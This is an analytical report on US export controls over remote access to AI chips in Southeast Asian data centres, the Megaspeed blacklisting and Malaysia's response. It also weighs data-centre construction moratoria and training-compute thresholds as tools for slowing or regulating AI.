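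As power and water limits push data centres out of Singapore to Johor, and on to Thailand and Batam, different officials become responsible for inspecting them. Thailand's government had no overall count of its data centres until 2026, so it is probably not ready to check the chips inside them.

The United States can influence these sites because nearly all of them want American chips. Companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to buy advanced ones in any country since November 2023, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing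 Capabilities*. A Malaysian or Singaporean company could therefore import the chips to Johor and rent them to a Chinese company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended that on 19 November 2026. It created two licence requirements:

- Anyone who sends or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world. BIS will decide case by case.
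- Anyone who sends advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil needs a licence, whoever the customer is. BIS considers these five countries to have a higher risk of *diversion*, the illegal passing-on of chips. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With the chip speeds and power figures used earlier for a 100 MW site, the threshold works out as follows:

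| | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score per chip | 15,800 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| Chips needed to reach 12 million | 758 | 300 | 86 |
| IT load | 1.1 MW | 0.6 MW | 0.3 MW |

Two racks of Rubin chips exceed the threshold. The Nusajaya campus in Johor, if it has about 580,000 H100-equivalents, has more than 700 times the threshold. Garcia Herrero is right that the rule covers almost any AI data centre. The table also shows that electricity records cannot enforce it, because no utility would notice a customer with a load of 0.3 MW.

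Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share their resources through a network, so owners cannot avoid it by dividing the work among them. It also applies if an owner imports chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese one.

Chinese companies may keep using the chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see, but this exemption is hard to police. The GPUs that rank videos can also train a language model on the same day. The two uses look alike from outside the building, so enforcement will depend on the data centre's records and the tenant's honesty.

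The rule is an *interim final rule*, so it already applies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February to obtain a licence or stop. Those that do neither face restrictions on future exports, which is a serious penalty because a site that cannot buy new chips falls further behind every year. Garcia Herrero expects the outcome to depend on talks between Washington and Beijing before their trade truce ends on 10 January. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never known to happen with a BIS rule.

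The rule also puts pressure on governments, because BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or sanctions on individual companies. So Malaysia now has a strong interest in enforcing this US rule.

### Megaspeed and Malaysia's response

On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, and six related companies on its Entity List, the American trade blacklist. Three of the seven are in Malaysia, three in Singapore and one in Thailand. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item covered by American export rules, and BIS will normally refuse one. American officials suspect Megaspeed of helping to move NVIDIA chips to China. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not claim that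 any took place. Megaspeed has described its business as lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that the American and Singaporean investigations continue.

Malaysia's trade ministry quickly had the national investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The ministry promised that Malaysia would not become a channel for getting round export controls. Less than a week earlier, the government had told data centres to comply with the new American rule (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required permits for sending American AI chips out of the country.

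It is fairly simple to avoid seven named companies but much harder to find every customer whose ultimate parent is in China, since a Singapore company may lease the hall for a client it does not name. Malaysia's export permits cover chips that leave the country, while the American rule covers chips that stay in place but are used for someone abroad. A Malaysian landlord who rents to a customer with a Chinese parent may therefore break American rules without breaking Malaysian law, so the ministry relies on warnings and on the industry's need for more chips.

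### What the rule may do to Johor's pipeline

The rule first affected deliveries. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NVIDIA was blocking shipments to those countries in late November while it and its partners worked out how to comply. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure probably counts the value of rental contracts. If it were instead the cost of building sites, it would represent about a third of a gigawatt at Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, but the actual capacity involved could be quite different.

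Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that investors had become "more selective" but had not pulled out. Projects that depend on Chinese customers may struggle to find lenders. Another source, a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, thought up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never be built. If half of the 12.3 GW of supply Malaysia had approved by August were never built, about 6.2 GW would remain, below the 8.4 GW of maximum demand the government expected in 2030.

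That would be a large change, but it rests on one anonymous person's guess about a whole region. The same source also said that operators signed big electricity contracts early to lock in a price, with half the capacity reserved for Chinese clients, because the expected profit outweighed the penalty for not using the power. Part of the lost capacity was therefore speculative from the start.

Some of Johor's scarce grid capacity may pass to American companies, which can still install the newest chips there because they are exempt from the licence for Malaysia. But the landlords hold the power contracts, so Microsoft or Amazon would have to rent from operators such as DayOne or buy them out. Garcia Herrero says the American private equity firms that own four of the region's ten largest operators are already considering sales. Johor has almost no vacant colocation space, so good halls should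 find new tenants if the servers are allowed in. Planned sites far from a ready substation are more likely to be dropped, because they needed a Chinese customer to justify the wait.

Chinese companies have fewer choices. Computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026, and Southeast Asia supplies about two thirds of it, according to figures Garcia Herrero cites from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. About 15% of China's compute is therefore in the region. Moving to Brazil or Finland would not help, because the licence requirement applies to the customer wherever the data centre is. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train at home and serve users from data centres abroad.

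They could also fill data centres abroad with Chinese chips, which the rule does not cover if they contain no American technology, but power limits matter a lot here. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of two leading Chinese chips at 55–75% below the H100's. If they draw about as much power each, a site with a capped connection could do only 25–45% of the work it could do with H100s, and a much smaller fraction of what it could do with Rubin chips. Where electricity is plentiful, as in China, a buyer can compensate by using more chips, but this isn't possible at Sedenak, where the substations are full.

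### Halting construction in order to slow AI

Most data-centre moratoria aim to protect a grid, a river or a neighbourhood. In December 2025, however, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to construction in the United States to "give democracy a chance to catch up" with AI. His concerns included lost jobs, the power of a few billionaires and the risk of losing control of the technology. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed protections on safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment. It would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

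Supporters of a halt to data-centre construction have some strong practical arguments. A halt is much easier to check than a promise about software, because satellites can confirm that construction has stopped. It doesn't require agreement on which AI abilities are dangerous. It also has an existing base of public support, because most Americans would oppose a data centre in their own community, whatever they think about AI risk.

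That coalition could easily split. Someone who objects to higher bills may be satisfied if the developer pays for its own power station, and someone who objects to water use may accept dry coolers, as happened in Uruguay. Neither change makes the AI any safer. People who want to slow AI would then lose most of their allies, and the data centre would face less local opposition.

The commonest reply is that displacement would cancel much of the effect. The export clause in the Sanders bill is an attempt to answer it, and a fairly serious one, because most of the world's advanced chips are of American design. A second objection is that a halt on buildings leaves existing halls free to install better chips. The sizes of both effects can be estimated. Suppose the United States has 70% of the world's AI compute and stops building for two years. Compute elsewhere grows 2.5-fold a year as before,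 while American sites gain only the 34% a year that comes from more efficient hardware. These are illustrative figures, and they leave out halls that were nearly finished when the halt began:

| | World compute after two years (now = 1) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 6.3 | |
| Halt, half the blocked capacity moves abroad | 4.7 | 4 months |
| Halt, nothing moves abroad | 3.1 | 9 months |

The two-year halt in construction would delay AI by four to nine months, while losing all of Johor's growth would delay it by 12 days. The delay might shrink after the halt, because chip factories would keep running during it. If buyers stored the chips, or investors saved their money, construction could surge when it restarted. A longer halt would make companies cut their chip orders, which would be harder to reverse and would slow AI more.

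A halt to data-centre construction would probably affect the most advanced models less than compute as a whole, because the leading AI companies use a minority of the world's compute and can outbid everyone else for the remaining data-centre space. A halt may still be worth having for someone worried about lost jobs, but it is poorly suited to concerns about the first dangerous system.

Legal duties are another obstacle when a regulator, rather than a legislature, imposes the halt. Ireland's energy regulator has told the High Court that its main job is security of supply. Most American utility commissions are similarly responsible for cost and reliability, and utilities generally must serve any customer who meets their terms. An official who refused a connection because the tenant might train a dangerous model would probably lose in court, because the law does not provide for refusal on that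 ground. Such officials also lack the expertise to judge whether a model is dangerous. Halts imposed because of grid limits end when the grid improves, regardless of developments in AI.

Some advocates of a pause want to control chips rather than data-centre buildings. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the race towards superhuman AI, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. This would directly target the AI development that worries them, but it is much harder to achieve than limits on buildings because the United States and China would have to agree. Inspectors would also have to find the chips through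 sales records rather than electricity use, since 16 H100s draw only about 23 kW.

### Site limits and training-compute thresholds

Several laws already apply to models that took more than a set amount of compute to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which brings extra duties to test the model and report incidents. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for frontier models at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including compute used for later fine-tuning. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that such thresholds should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that decisions about safeguards should rest on other evidence.

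A megawatt cap limits how fast a site can reach a threshold, and rarely whether it can. If a training run achieves a third of the chips' theoretical 8-bit speed, an illustrative figure, the times are:

| Site | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW connection, H100s | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 10 MW connection, Rubin | 10 days | 14 weeks |
| 100 MW connection, H100s | 4 days | 5 weeks |
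| 100 MW connection, Rubin | 1 day | 10 days |

To keep a three-month training run below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a government would have to limit each site to about 10 MW and lower the cap with every new generation of chips. It would also have to stop companies from linking sites, which large developers already do for their biggest runs. A 10 MW cap would also rule out most ordinary cloud data centres. Singapore's awards of 50 MW each are strict by national standards, but any of the four winners could host a run that passes the European threshold within days.

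The duties under these laws do not depend on where the chips are. A company that sells a model in the EU has to meet the AI Act whether it trained the model in Dublin, Johor or Texas, so a refusal in Dublin does not exempt it. Evidence is harder to gather when a training run is spread over five sites, because each utility would see only its own share and only the developer would know the total. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered sites as well as models, requiring reports on any cluster able to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A 100 MW site full of H100s would have fallen just below that threshold, while the same site with Rubin chips would reach more than three times the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

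Electricity records can still help to check what a developer reports, because they put a ceiling on the computing a site could have done. On the same assumptions, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 61 GWh at the computing equipment with H100s, and 17 GWh with Rubin. A site that used 10 GWh in the months before a model's release could not have trained it past the Californian threshold with any chip on sale. A site that used 100 GWh might have done so, or might have used the electricity to answer users' requests. To rule out a large run, a regulator would need records from every site the developer had used, including those in countries that have no reason to share them.
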